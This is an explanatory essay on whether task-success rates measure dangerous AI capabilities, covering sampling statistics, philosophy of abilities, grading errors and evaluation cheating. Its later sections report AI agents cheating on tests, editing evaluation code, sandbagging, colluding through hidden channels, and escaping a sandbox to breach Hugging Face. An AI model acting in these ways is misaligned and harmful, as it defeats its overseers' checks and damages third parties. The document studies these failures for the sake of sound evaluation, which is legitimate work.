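# Are task-success rates enough to assess dangerous capabilities in AI?

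## What a task-success rate is and what it is used to show

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model has an ability that could cause or enable large-scale harm, such as attacking computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon. The models are general-purpose systems, like OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude, that take written instructions and can operate a computer to carry them out. Testers give a model a task that stands in for some part of the harmful activity and let it try several times. The task-success rate is the share of tries that succeed. Companies and governments rely heavily on this rate when they decide whether a model needs stronger safeguards or should be released.

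Tests of this kind are recent. Earlier evaluations mostly measured bias, truthfulness and toxicity. In *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) argued for extending them to harms on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars. They reasoned that as models grow, they gain abilities that developers did not individually choose, some of them unforeseen, so someone has to test for them. They wanted testers to examine both what a model can do and whether it is inclined to do harm with it. Their rule of thumb was to treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would suffice for extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it misbehaves on its own. Under that rule, the capability test comes first, and if a model does alarmingly well on it, the developer has to supply strong evidence that the model is still safe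 to deploy.

Before GPT-4 and Claude were widely released, ARC Evals tested whether they could spread and sustain themselves without human help. ARC Evals was then a team at the nonprofit Alignment Research Center and later became the independent evaluator METR. The leading companies now run such tests in-house and also hire outside testers. The British government set up the AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2023, and within about two years it had studied more than 30 of the most advanced systems. AISI also works with its American counterpart, and lists a joint pre-release test of OpenAI's o1 model in December 2024.

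### One test, part by part

For example, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (April 2026) reports a test on a "cyber range" that the institute built. A cyber range is a simulated company network in which experts arrange machines, services and weaknesses into a chain of attack, starting after the intruder has gained a foothold. This range, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete it.

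The model receives instructions, here an explicit direction to attack, and works in an environment, here the simulated network. It uses tools through software called a "harness" or "scaffold", which passes its commands to the machines and returns the results. One attempt, from the instructions to the graded result, is a run. AISI capped each run at 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. A grader, which may be a program, another model or a person, decides whether the run succeeded. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* separates the transcript of a run, meaning everything the model wrote and did, from its outcome. A booking agent may write that it has booked your flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. In a hacking test, a program can check whether the model has obtained a protected piece of data.

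Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, was the first model to take over the whole network, which it did in 3 of its 10 runs. Across all ten runs it completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. If the three successful runs completed all 32 steps, the seven failed runs averaged about 18. The success rate would still have been 30% if those seven runs had never left the first machine.

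The 30% also depends on the model's set-up. AISI found that Mythos Preview was still improving as it approached the token limit, and expected a larger budget to raise the result. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports a gap of 6 percentage points on a single coding benchmark between the most and least generous allocations of computing resources, which is often more than the gap between top models on a leaderboard. Testers of dangerous capabilities therefore choose conditions that resemble a capable attacker's. For one exercise with seven models, AISI left internet access on and had the developers' protective filters switched off.

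### From a handful of runs to a probability

A model in a given set-up has some probability p of completing the task in one run. We cannot observe p directly, but if the model succeeds in s of n runs, the natural estimate is s/n. Three successes in 10 runs give an estimate of 30%. With only 10 runs, this estimate is very imprecise. The exact 95% confidence interval, roughly the values of p reasonably consistent with the data, is 7% to 65%.

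That width matters when people compare models. AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview on the same range and counted 6 successes in 10, double the earlier count. This is weak evidence of improvement, because two versions that both had a true success rate of 45% would differ by three or more successes in about a quarter of such comparisons. The better evidence is that the newer version also solved a second range, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 runs, after the earlier version had failed to complete it. Small samples are normal here because long runs are expensive. The seven-model exercise covered two ranges in 122 runs, or about nine runs per model on each range.

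An attacker may not care much about p for a single run, because an attacker can try again. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k.

At a 30% success rate per attempt, ten attempts give a 97% chance of at least one success. At 1%, which most people would treat as inability, 300 attempts give a 95% chance. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports a median cost of $168 for a successful run by an OpenAI model on a much harder range. At that price, 300 attempts would cost about $50,000, which is not a lot of money for an organised criminal group.

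In the opposite case, every attempt must succeed. The probability of this is p^k, which falls quickly as k grows. Anthropic gives the example of a 75% success rate, which leaves only a 42% chance of three successes in a row. Which formula fits depends on the harm. Someone probing thousands of neglected servers needs only one success, but if a first failure would alert the victim, the attacker has a single try, so the relevant number is p.

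The independence assumption is restrictive. If a model averages 30% over a suite of ten tasks, it might have a 30% chance on each, in which case ten tries per task would probably solve nearly all of them. Or it might always solve three and never solve the other seven, in which case retrying wouldn't help. Testers can distinguish these cases only by reporting results for each task, or by reporting both the average success rate and the share of tasks solved at least once. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside security firm's study of an OpenAI model, reports that the model solved 20 of 22 challenges (91%) at least once in one suite, and had an average success rate of 59% in another. These percentages measure different things, so they aren't directly comparable.

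Now suppose that a model fails every time. Thirty runs and no successes look like a clean result, and the estimate s/n is zero. But how large could p be and still produce thirty failures with a probability of at least 5%? Solve

(1 − p)^30 = 0.05

and p comes out at about 9.5%. Statisticians have a shortcut for this, the "rule of three": after n failures and no successes, the 95% upper limit on p is about 3/n. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very nearly −3, and because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. The table shows how slowly the limit falls, and what it would mean for an attacker with ten independent tries.

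| Runs, all failures | Highest p still compatible (95%) | Chance of at least one success in 10 new attempts at that p |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 95% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 63% |
| 100 | 3% | 26% |
| 300 | 1% | 9.5% |

These are upper limits, and the true p may well be zero. But thirty failures in thirty runs cannot distinguish a model that is incapable from one that succeeds one time in eleven. Perfect scores are similarly imprecise, since twelve successes in twelve runs are compatible, at the same level of confidence, with a p as low as 78%.

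### Ruling a capability in and ruling it out

People use task-success rates to infer from a model's success that it has a capability (a rule-in inference), or from its failure that it lacks one (a rule-out inference).

One genuine success is enough to show that a model can do something, provided that the task resembles the ability in question, so the success rate hardly matters for this purpose. AISI worded its conclusion along these lines, saying that Mythos Preview is "at least capable" of attacking small, weakly defended company networks once someone has given it access. AISI left open whether the model could break into a well-defended network, because the test range had no active defenders and no penalty for actions that would set off an alarm.

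Ruling out a capability is harder than showing that a model has it, because the claim covers everything a determined person might get the model to do. It takes many runs, serious effort at elicitation (drawing out the model's best performance), and a task that the model could not fail for a reason unrelated to the capability. Such failures are common. When the first version of Mythos Preview failed on Cooling Tower, a range built around industrial control systems, AISI warned against concluding that the model was bad at attacking such systems, because it had got stuck in the ordinary office-network part. Anthropic goes further and treats a 0% score over many runs of a current model as usually a sign that the task is broken. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a technical report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers, adds that a model may score low because it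 refuses to engage with the questions or deliberately underperforms.

When a test is easier than the real task, failure is much more informative than success. An undefended range is therefore better suited to ruling a capability out. If a model cannot take over an unguarded network, after a proper effort to get its best performance, it probably cannot take over a guarded one. Ruling a capability in requires a test at least as hard as the situation of concern. AISI moved toward such tests during 2026. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) covers a range with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way through. GPT-6.2 Astra solved the range in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. These results show that the two Astra models can solve a range with stronger defences, which no success rate on The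 Last Ones could have shown.

To argue that a model is safe, developers need to rule out dangerous capabilities, and the Frontier Model Forum describes three common ways to do this. A developer can show that the new model scores consistently below an older one already judged safe. It can show that the model lacks a skill that experts regard as a bottleneck, such as guiding a novice through laboratory work. Or it can simulate a large part of the threat from start to finish, with and without the model, and find that the model makes little difference. Besides the success rate, the first argument depends on whether the benchmarks track the risk, the second on whether the experts picked the true bottleneck (more runs would not correct a wrong choice), and the third on whether the simulation was realistic.

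The rule-out argument increasingly fails. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing "could not rule out" meaningful help to novices developing biological weapons. In 2026, OpenAI concluded that "we cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities" in GPT-6 Astra, referring to the highest level of cyber risk in its safety framework (quoted in SiliconANGLE). Such a statement means that the developer can no longer show that the capability is absent and has chosen to act as though it might be present. This falls well short of showing that the model has it.

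A well-run test can still mislead if it has low construct validity or low external validity, terms used by psychologists and statisticians. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is supposed to measure, and external validity is the degree to which its results hold in other settings. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) applies both concepts to AI evaluations. A cyber range that mostly rewarded familiarity with one piece of software would have low construct validity, and a range without defenders has low external validity.

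### Two models with the same score

According to AISI, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved The Last Ones range in 3 of 10 runs, the same score as the first Mythos Preview. Going by the success rate alone, the two models are equally dangerous on this task, but they could still differ in other properties that matter for risk.

Generalization is how far success carries over to tasks nobody tested. Planning depth is how many dependent steps ahead a model takes into account when it chooses an action. Robustness to novelty is whether performance holds up in situations unlike any the model has seen. These concerns date back to at least 2023, when Shevlane and colleagues listed long-horizon planning among dangerous capabilities. Their entry covered adapting to unexpected obstacles and generalizing to novel settings without relying heavily on trial and error.

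Two models can have the same success rate but work in different ways. One might get through a range by trial and error, trying every technique it knows on every machine until something works, while another works out the layout of the network and picks its route. With a limit of 100 million tokens and no alarms to trip, both might finish three times in ten. On a monitored network, the one using trial and error would probably get caught first. Testers can sometimes see such differences in how the runs went. Constantin reports that on Zero Energy, AISI saw the models form hypotheses, run experiments and build or repair their own tools, which it had not seen on its ranges before and which a tally of 12 out of 12 does not record.

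One could reply that if the two models really differ, their success rates will also differ on some other task, such as the same network with an alarm fitted. In that case, the testers need more tasks, and success rates could still be the right measure.

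## Whether a capability is more than reliable success

The suggestion that two models which really differ will also differ on some other task assumes that having a capability just means succeeding reliably under suitable conditions. Philosophers call this kind of view behaviourist, because it defines abilities by what a system does or would do and leaves out how it does it. If this view is right, a success rate is the right kind of measurement for a dangerous capability, and testers need to worry only about which tasks they run, how often and under what conditions. Opponents hold that how a system succeeds is part of what it can do. If so, adding more tasks would not make a success rate the right kind of measurement.

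### Abilities as dispositions

In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), the philosopher Gilbert Ryle treated many mental terms as names for dispositions, which are properties like brittleness. A glass is brittle even while it sits untouched on a shelf. For Ryle, its brittleness was just the fact that it breaks easily, not a hidden cause of breaking. Daniel Dennett makes a similar point in *Re-Introducing The Concept of Mind*, that you can know everything worth knowing about bank balances without any idea of what machinery the bank uses to maintain them.

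Ryle distinguished skills from habits, so he didn't count every repeated success as skill. He thought a skilled person is ready to notice and correct slips and to learn from other people's examples. These are still facts about what the person would do, but they cover many more situations than one test does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gilbert Ryle* warns that the usual summary of Ryle misunderstands him, so it is safer to treat behaviourism here as a separate position than as his considered view.

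The simplest precise version of the position is the "conditional analysis", on which someone can do A if and only if she would do A if she tried. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) names David Hume as a forerunner and describes counterexamples in both directions. For example, a good golfer may try an easy putt and miss, though she can surely make putts like that one. The philosopher Romy Jaster avoids this problem by requiring success in a sufficiently high proportion of the relevant possible situations in which the person intends to succeed. This is close to a task-success rate, with possible situations in place of test runs.

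In the other counterexample, from Keith Lehrer, a man has a pathological aversion to red sweets. He would take one if he chose to, but he is unable to choose to. The conditional is therefore true even though he lacks the ability to take one. Some philosophers have replaced the conditional with a disposition to succeed when trying, but Vetter and Jaster (2017), in *Dispositional accounts of abilities*, argue that this version has some of the same problems.

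AI researchers often use behaviourist definitions without calling them that. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) defines capability on a task by the model's probability of solving it. The model counts as reliably capable if this probability is above a threshold δ, which is set to exclude lucky guesses, and the task is effectively impossible for it if the probability is below a tiny value ε. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) defines capability as a stable pattern of performance over groups of similar test items, and treats a single failure as "an observation rather than a diagnosis".

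### The conditional analysis for AI models

The philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, adapted the conditional analysis to language models. They start from a view they think most AI researchers hold, that a model can do X if it reliably does X under some set of conditions. They object that a model might succeed by coincidence. Suppose a user tells a model to answer 57 whatever the question, and then asks for the sum of 23 and 34. The model answers 57, which is correct but is no evidence that it can add.

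They therefore add a condition about what the model "tries" to do. They use this word as shorthand for cases where the best explanation of the model's output is that the output is directed at doing X, without claiming that the model has intentions or a will. A model can do X if and only if, under some set of background conditions and reliably across the queries that test for X, it succeeds at X whenever it tries to do X.

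One proposed test of whether a model is trying to do X is to change the query in two ways. The output should change when the difference matters to X and stay the same when it doesn't. A model that is adding will answer 58 when someone replaces 23 with 24 in "23 + 34", and will still answer 57 when asked for "the sum of 23 and 34". The model instructed to answer 57 fails the first check. A model instructed to pick a random number between 50 and 60, which happened to land on 57, will usually fail the second. A model can also try without succeeding. If its answers were always one too low, 56 and then 57, it would be trying to add and failing.

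On a cyber range, testers might make the corresponding changes by moving a weakness to another machine, which should change the agent's attack, and by renaming the machines, which should not. An agent rarely produces the same long transcript twice, so testers would have to compare something coarser, such as its route through the network. Harding and Sharadin leave open how to test for trying in systems that use a language model as one component among several.

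Harding and Sharadin use "reliably" to mean success across a range of queries, not repeated success on one query. They illustrate why reliability is needed with an imaginary program that picks every token at random. The program could produce the correct answer to any question, but we wouldn't say it can answer questions, because its chance of producing a particular 20-token answer from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens is one in 10^100.

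They give no percentage for reliability and note that the threshold depends on the capability, since for some harmful outputs a single success in any situation may be a concern. This exception matters a great deal for dangerous capabilities, because attackers can often retry. With δ set at 50%, a model that succeeds 1% of the time would not count as capable, even though it might be useful to a patient attacker. It makes more sense to base the threshold on how many attempts an attacker can make. The random program would still fall below it, because nobody can make 10^100 attempts.

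### Prompts, refusals and further training

Harding and Sharadin identify a language model with its architecture and its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. They treat everything else, including the prompt, the sampling method and any filters, as background conditions. A better prompt therefore reveals a capability the model already has. Putting a few solved examples before the question helps get the model to attempt the intended task, and asking it to reason step by step raises the chance that an attempt succeeds.

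The difference is clear when a model refuses some requests. Suppose testers send 100 requests for attack code, and the model declines 60, attempts 40 and succeeds at 30. Its raw success rate is 30%, but its success rate among attempts is 75%. The testers then use a "jailbreak", a prompt designed to get around refusals, and the model attempts 95 requests and succeeds at 71. The raw rate rises to 71%, while the rate among attempts stays at about 75%. Under Harding and Sharadin's protocol, testers discard outputs that aren't attempts, repeat the test under several sets of conditions, and credit the model with the capability if it succeeds reliably under any of them. A fair comparison of two models may therefore need a different prompt for each. Harding and Sharadin also warn against relying on the rate among attempts when the attempts cover a narrow range of queries. In the first test, for example,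 the model might have attempted only the 40 easiest requests.

Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples, changes the model's parameters, so by their definition it produces a different model. However, if a very small amount of fine-tuning brings out a skill, they take this as indirect evidence that the original model already had it. They suggest that the amount of computation required could measure how hard the skill is to elicit.

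Developers also train models further to decline harmful requests, commonly by rewarding the answers that people prefer. Harding and Sharadin argue that this mostly makes a model attempt the harmful thing less often, and that for most capabilities it doesn't affect the model's success when it does try. As evidence, they cite jailbreaks and how easily more fine-tuning undoes the training. But if the training worked so well that no prompt could ever produce an attempt, it would be natural to say that the model had lost the ability, even if an attempt would succeed. This is the same problem as in the red sweets example. They mention one possible repair, which is to require that a suitable action be practically available to the model, meaning that the model has some real probability of producing it.

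This answer seems right for a person who can only send prompts. It's less reassuring if someone steals the parameters and can retrain the model. The retrained model might count as a different model by definition, but that would hardly affect the risk.

Harding and Sharadin say that a model with a perfect filter on its outputs keeps its general ability, much as a vase in thick bubble wrap is still fragile, but that the combination of model and filter lacks that ability. Testers measure the model's ability when they switch filters off and the product's ability when they leave them on.

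### A machine that answers from a table

Ned Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, argued that intelligence can't consist only of behaviour. He imagined a machine that could hold a sensible typed conversation for an hour with anyone, on any subject. To build it, a large team lists every hour-long typed conversation in which one party's remarks are all sensible. The list is enormous but finite, because people can type only finitely many strings of letters in an hour.

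When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds all the conversations on its list that begin with that sentence, picks one at random and types its second line. When the judge replies, the machine keeps only the conversations that match everything typed so far, picks one and types its next line. It repeats this until the hour is up. It will respond sensibly to anything, but Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers did all the thinking in advance.

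Philosophers dispute the conclusion. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that the machine is unintelligent because of its linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes. We don't need to settle this to answer the question of capability, though, because Block accepts that the machine has the capacity to produce sensible replies. His argument depends on this, because he wants to show that something can have the capacity without the intelligence. Harding and Sharadin reach a similar verdict about a man who has memorized every Ming vase in existence. It seems fair to say that he can tell the real ones from forgeries.

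Block does deny this capacity to a two-way radio, even though it also gives sensible replies when there's an intelligent person at the other end. So the output in a single conversation doesn't show which system has the capacity, but cutting the signal would. The radio would go silent, while Block's machine would keep talking. Similarly, if a model fetches an answer from the internet during a run, testers can disconnect it to find out what it can do alone.

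Nobody could build the machine as Block describes it. He roughly estimates that there are 10^15 meaningful sentences of twenty words, which gives 10^1500 conversations of a hundred sentences each, more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because his target is a claim about the concept of intelligence. That's a reasonable defence of a philosophical argument, but a machine that can't be built is much less of a worry for someone testing a real model. No physical table could cover a sufficiently varied family of tasks. If a model succeeds across such a family, on tasks that nobody could have prepared it for, it must be doing something more general than looking up answers.

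Block suggests a more realistic hybrid, with a relatively small store of conversations and a bag of tricks, which might do as well as most people in a test. Real models can resemble it. Harding and Sharadin discuss BERT, an older language model that scored well on tests of whether one statement follows from others. Much of its success came from three shallow rules, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. Other researchers discovered this by testing BERT on examples where the rules gave the wrong answer, and its performance fell. A behaviourist could accept this evidence, since it came from better test questions.

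### Competence and performance

Another challenge comes from the linguist Noam Chomsky's distinction between competence, the knowledge a system has, and performance, what it does when called on to use that knowledge. A native English speaker who accidentally says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the past tense of "swim". Someone who gets lost in a sentence with several nested clauses may know all the grammar but run out of working memory. The psychologist Firestone (2020) argues in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* that people comparing humans with machines have neglected this distinction.

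Firestone's examples show how psychologists separate competence from performance. Babies drop their toys as if they don't know that unsupported things fall, but this may be because they have poor control over their hands. Researchers therefore showed them puppet shows in which some objects rested on a surface and others floated in the air. The babies stared longer at the floating ones, apparently because they expected them to fall. The opposite result came from a chimpanzee called Nim. Chimpanzees raised around people don't learn to speak, but this might only mean that they have the wrong vocal tract, so Nim's trainers taught him American Sign Language. He learned some words and short phrases but never the syntax, which makes it more likely that chimpanzees lack the competence for language.

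In both cases, the researchers learned about competence by setting up a different test and observing behaviour, whether staring at a puppet show or signing. The examples show that failure on one test can be weak evidence of inability. Behaviourists already accept this, which is why they speak of success under suitable conditions.

Chomsky's use of the distinction between competence and performance is harder for behaviourists to explain. He holds that our mechanisms for understanding language have the capacity to handle sentences of any length, including sentences that would take more than a lifetime to read. No test could show this directly. A behaviourist might say that we would understand such sentences if we had unlimited memory and never died. Block replies that this relies on a theory about the inside of the mind, since it assumes that memory could grow while language processing stayed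 the same. If the two are closely bound together, the supposition may make no sense.

This is a good objection, because we can't say which conditions are suitable without knowing which limits are part of a capability and which only get in its way. In AI, testers can often check by removing a limit. Giving Mythos Preview a larger token budget, for example, would show how much AISI's cap was holding it back. But we can't allow every change. Block observes that if we did, we'd have to say that Jimmy Carter has the capacity to bear children, since surgeons in some possible world have given him a womb. Similarly, enough additional training could give a model many skills it now lacks. It helps to measure how much training it takes to bring out a skill, as Harding and Sharadin suggest, but we would still have to decide how much is too much for the skill to count as one the model already has.

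### Two systems with 90 successes each

Suppose a family of 10,000 tasks, each of which is to break into a different small simulated network. Testers choose 100 of the tasks and try two systems on them. Each system solves 90. One is a lookup table that contains only working attacks for the 90 networks it breaks into. The other is a solver that scans a network, identifies its weaknesses and chooses an attack. It can solve 90% of the whole family. For simplicity, assume that each system either always or never solves a given task.

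| | Lookup table | Solver |
|---|---|---|
| Solved among the 100 tested tasks | 90 | 90 |
| Solved among the 9,900 untested tasks | 0 | 8,910 |
| Share of the whole family solved | 0.9% | 90% |

A behaviourist can tell these systems apart without looking inside them, by testing them on randomly chosen new tasks. If a system solves even one, it isn't the lookup table, because the table fails every new task. The solver fails only one in ten, so each failure multiplies the odds that the system is the lookup table by ten.

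Testers who have no new tasks can modify the old ones, as Harding and Sharadin suggest. If they move the weakness in a network to another machine, the table will either repeat an attack that no longer works or return nothing. If the test for trying is taken literally, returning nothing passes its first half because the output has changed. But it then counts as a failed attempt, so the table still doesn't qualify as having a general ability.

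The lookup table can break into 90 particular networks but not into small networks in general, and a score of 90 out of 100 is compatible with either ability. Which one matters depends on the situations the system will meet. Harding and Sharadin point out that an auctioneer might usefully employ someone who has memorized every vase that comes through the auction house, even if he would be helpless with any other vase. Similarly, if the 90 networks were exact copies of real companies' networks, the lookup table would be as dangerous to those companies as the solver, though it wouldn't endanger anyone else.

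Suppose somebody extends the table to include a working attack for every network that the solver can break into. Followers of Block could say that the solver understands networks and the table doesn't, and they might be right. But if the two systems send the same commands to the same machines, they do the same damage. For assessing danger, then, the disagreement is mostly about what a system would do in untested cases. Neither behaviourists nor their opponents can infer this from the existing score, and formal results on finite test sets confirm that the score alone doesn't determine it.

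### Looking inside in order to predict

Knowing how a system works can make it much easier to predict what it will do in untested cases. Suppose a calculator program has correctly added 100 pairs of two-digit numbers. An engineer who reads the code might notice that it stores totals as signed 32-bit integers. She can then predict that it will go wrong on totals above 2,147,483,647, although nobody has entered numbers that large. Her evidence comes from inside the program, but her conclusion is about its behavior. Similarly, someone who inspected the two systems in the network example would find a list of stored attacks in one and a scanning procedure in the other, without having to run any new tasks.

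Harding and Sharadin regard their test for trying as only one possible test, and they describe cases where it falls short. In translation, for instance, almost any change to the input matters, so testers may have no irrelevant change to make. It can also be unclear how much testers must reword a question to rule out a memorized answer, and any set of outputs is compatible with several explanations. In such cases, Harding and Sharadin suggest examining the model's internal representations and intervening on them. They also accept that some capabilities may be impossible to distinguish by behaviour under any conditions, such as genuine understanding of language and mere sensitivity to which words occur together, though people concerned only with danger don't need to resolve that problem.

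Testers can also learn more from the transcripts. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) studies saturated tests, on which models score too high for the test to distinguish between them. Transcripts from these tests still contained information about the models' capabilities, and judging the transcripts in pairs was the best way to extract it. In some domains, the models' reasoning and tool use contained this information but their messages did not. Testers who keep only the success rate lose useful evidence, whichever theory of capability they hold, since even behaviourists can use a transcript as a record of behaviour.

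Inner workings could also matter when somebody modifies a system. Even if the extended lookup table and the solver gave identical answers on every task in the family, retraining them or connecting them to new tools might improve the solver much more. A behaviourist can describe this as a difference in what the two systems would do after the modification. But testers would be unlikely to try it unless they already had some idea of how the systems worked.

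## False successes and false failures in a test run

Testers often miscount successes, although behaviourists and their opponents both assume the count is correct. A grader may record a false success by passing a run in which the model never did the task. It may also record a false failure when a tool breaks or the model refuses, even though the model has the ability.

A little algebra shows what these errors do to a success rate. Let t be the share of runs in which the model would complete the task under fair conditions, m the share of those runs that count as failures anyway, and f the share of all other runs that count as successes. The measured success rate is

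t(1 − m) + (1 − t)f.

If t is 30%, m is 20% and f is 10%, the measured rate is 24% + 7% = 31%. That's close to the true rate only because the two errors almost cancel, and nearly a quarter of the counted successes are false. On a task that the model can't do at all, t is zero and every counted success is false.

False successes do the most harm when testers want to show that a model has a capability, since one genuine success is enough to show it. If a model has no ability and f is only 1%, 100 runs still have a 63% chance of producing at least one apparent success. False failures do the most harm when testers want to rule a capability out. Thirty failures in thirty runs are compatible with a measured rate of up to 9.5%, and if half the runs that should succeed fail for unrelated reasons, t could be as high as 19%. The problem is often worse, because the same fault tends to recur in every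 run. If the test machine lacks a program that the task requires, m is 100% and repeating the test adds no information.

### What researchers found in the logs

Finding such errors requires reading the logs. The log of a run contains the instructions, the model's reasoning and actions, the responses of its tools, its final answer and the grade. For *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) read hundreds of logs from prominent tests of AI agents, which are models that use tools to work through a task. They then checked their findings against reports from METR, AISI and other evaluators.

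The survey sorts the problems into three groups. In the first, the score didn't reflect the model's capability, which the survey calls a failure of internal validity (close to low construct validity). In the second, the capability was real but probably wouldn't carry over to ordinary use. In the third, a correct result hid a harmful or forbidden action along the way. The survey is qualitative, so it gives no overall error rate, but it collects figures from individual tests, some of them large.

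Scores were too high when agents found a way around the task. Web-browsing agents found the test's dataset online and copied the answers. (Memorizing answers during training is a separate problem, called contamination.) Coding agents found a later version of the software they were supposed to repair, which already included the repair. Some agents changed the evaluation code so that it always reported success.

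Problems with tool use and grading made some scores too low. In some tests, errors in using tools accounted for half or more of the failures. A scoring bug in HCAST, a set of software tasks, led METR to underestimate Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance by 16%. On CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce scientific results, Claude Opus 4.5's performance was underestimated by 17% because the grader was too strict about small numerical differences.

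Kirgis and colleagues also examined one test task by task. In τ-Bench Airline, an agent handles requests from a simulated airline customer, looks things up in a database and has to follow the airline's written policy. The score is the share of tasks that the agent completes in all five tries. The researchers started with tasks that almost every agent failed, and with tasks that the more capable agents failed more often than the weaker ones, which is a good sign that the task is faulty. Two language models then judged the failed runs, and the researchers checked every task themselves. They found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks. Nine had an expected answer that contradicted the airline's policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors.

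When Kirgis and colleagues left these tasks out, the average score of 13 models rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. Both scores amount to about ten tasks passed, first out of 50 and then out of 25. The faulty tasks had therefore added almost nothing to the models' scores, and removing them raised the average by halving the number of tasks counted. The researchers looked for faults only in failed runs, so their method could not have found tasks that were too easy to pass, and the corrected average may still include false successes.

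A test of a dangerous capability such as hacking has the same parts as a customer service test, and any of them can go wrong in the same way. Another pair of models in the airline logs, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo, had about the same score, but GPT-4 Turbo was roughly four times as likely to give in when a customer pressed for something the policy forbade.

### Shortcuts and cheating

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as reaching a goal through a shortcut that the task rules out or was never meant to allow. AISI uses the word without implying that the model intends to deceive anyone. In its cyber tests, a model has to find a "flag", a string of letters and numbers hidden in a simulated system. It is supposed to hack, but only within a defined scope. Cheating includes searching the internet for the solution, attacking the machine that runs the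 test, and probing the evaluation software in case it leaks the answer.

AISI had another language model check the runs of five models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and all five had tried to cheat without being prompted to. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, GPT-5.4 had the highest rate at 14.1%, or 67 of 475 runs, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol at 12.6%, GPT-5.5 at 11.4%, Claude Opus 4.7 at 9.1% and Claude Mythos Preview at 7.8%. These are lower bounds, because the checking model may have missed some cases. Cheating did not consistently rise or fall with capability, and AISI thinks the rate depends heavily on how a developer trains its models.

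The percentages count attempts to cheat, many of which fail. AISI's staff review transcripts by hand before publishing a capability result, and as far as they know, their published figures include no successful cheats. The rates are therefore closer to a measure of how much could go wrong without that review, and don't mean that AISI's scores are 8 to 14 points too high.

METR (2026) tried to estimate the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model completes in half its attempts. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software, and the estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored the runs in which it cheated.

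| How METR scored the cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Outside the range METR considers reliable |

None of these choices is clearly right. If we count a cheating run as a failure, we assume that the model couldn't have done the task honestly, though sometimes it could have, and counting the run as a success assumes that it always could. The cheating was so concentrated that leaving those runs out gave METR no data at all for several long tasks, which were the most informative ones. METR didn't regard any of the three numbers as a robust measurement. It relied instead on other benchmark scores and the general trend to conclude that the model was not far ahead of competing models.

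One could object that finding a route the designers overlooked is also a sign of ability, and that a real attacker wouldn't follow the rules either. Kirgis and colleagues reply that a test is supposed to predict what a model will do elsewhere, so it matters whether the success would survive a small change in the set-up. I think both points are right, but about different abilities. If an agent looks up the answer, we learn that it can search the web but nothing about its hacking. Breaking into the machine that holds the answer does show that an agent can hack, possibly better than the task required. Recording either run only as a "success" would wrongly credit the agent with solving the task as intended.

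### The ExploitGym and Hugging Face incident

The clearest example comes from July 2026, when OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym. Researchers from UC Berkeley, the Max Planck Institute and two other universities designed this benchmark to measure whether a model can turn a reported software flaw into a working attack (Willison, 2026). The model shows that it has succeeded by producing a flag. OpenAI had reduced the models' refusals to estimate their maximum ability, and had confined them to an environment without direct internet access (OpenAI, 2026).

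The models found a previously unknown flaw in a service inside the test environment and used it to reach the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, where they took control of servers and obtained credentials and a limited amount of private data. Hugging Face's security team detected and stopped the breach, and disclosed it on July 16 without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI's own monitoring flagged unusual activity on July 19, and staff linked it to the breach the next day.

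Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, then investigated. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, although OpenAI had meant each to work alone. They sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

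Most of this began with tasks that may have had no solution. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that none of the company's models had ever produced a correct answer for 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other. In a smaller case, AISI accidentally set up an impossible task, and the model kept trying to cheat until it ran code on an outside service in an attempt to get into AISI's evaluation systems. A broken task normally produces a false failure, but it can also lead a sufficiently persistent model to attempt a false success.

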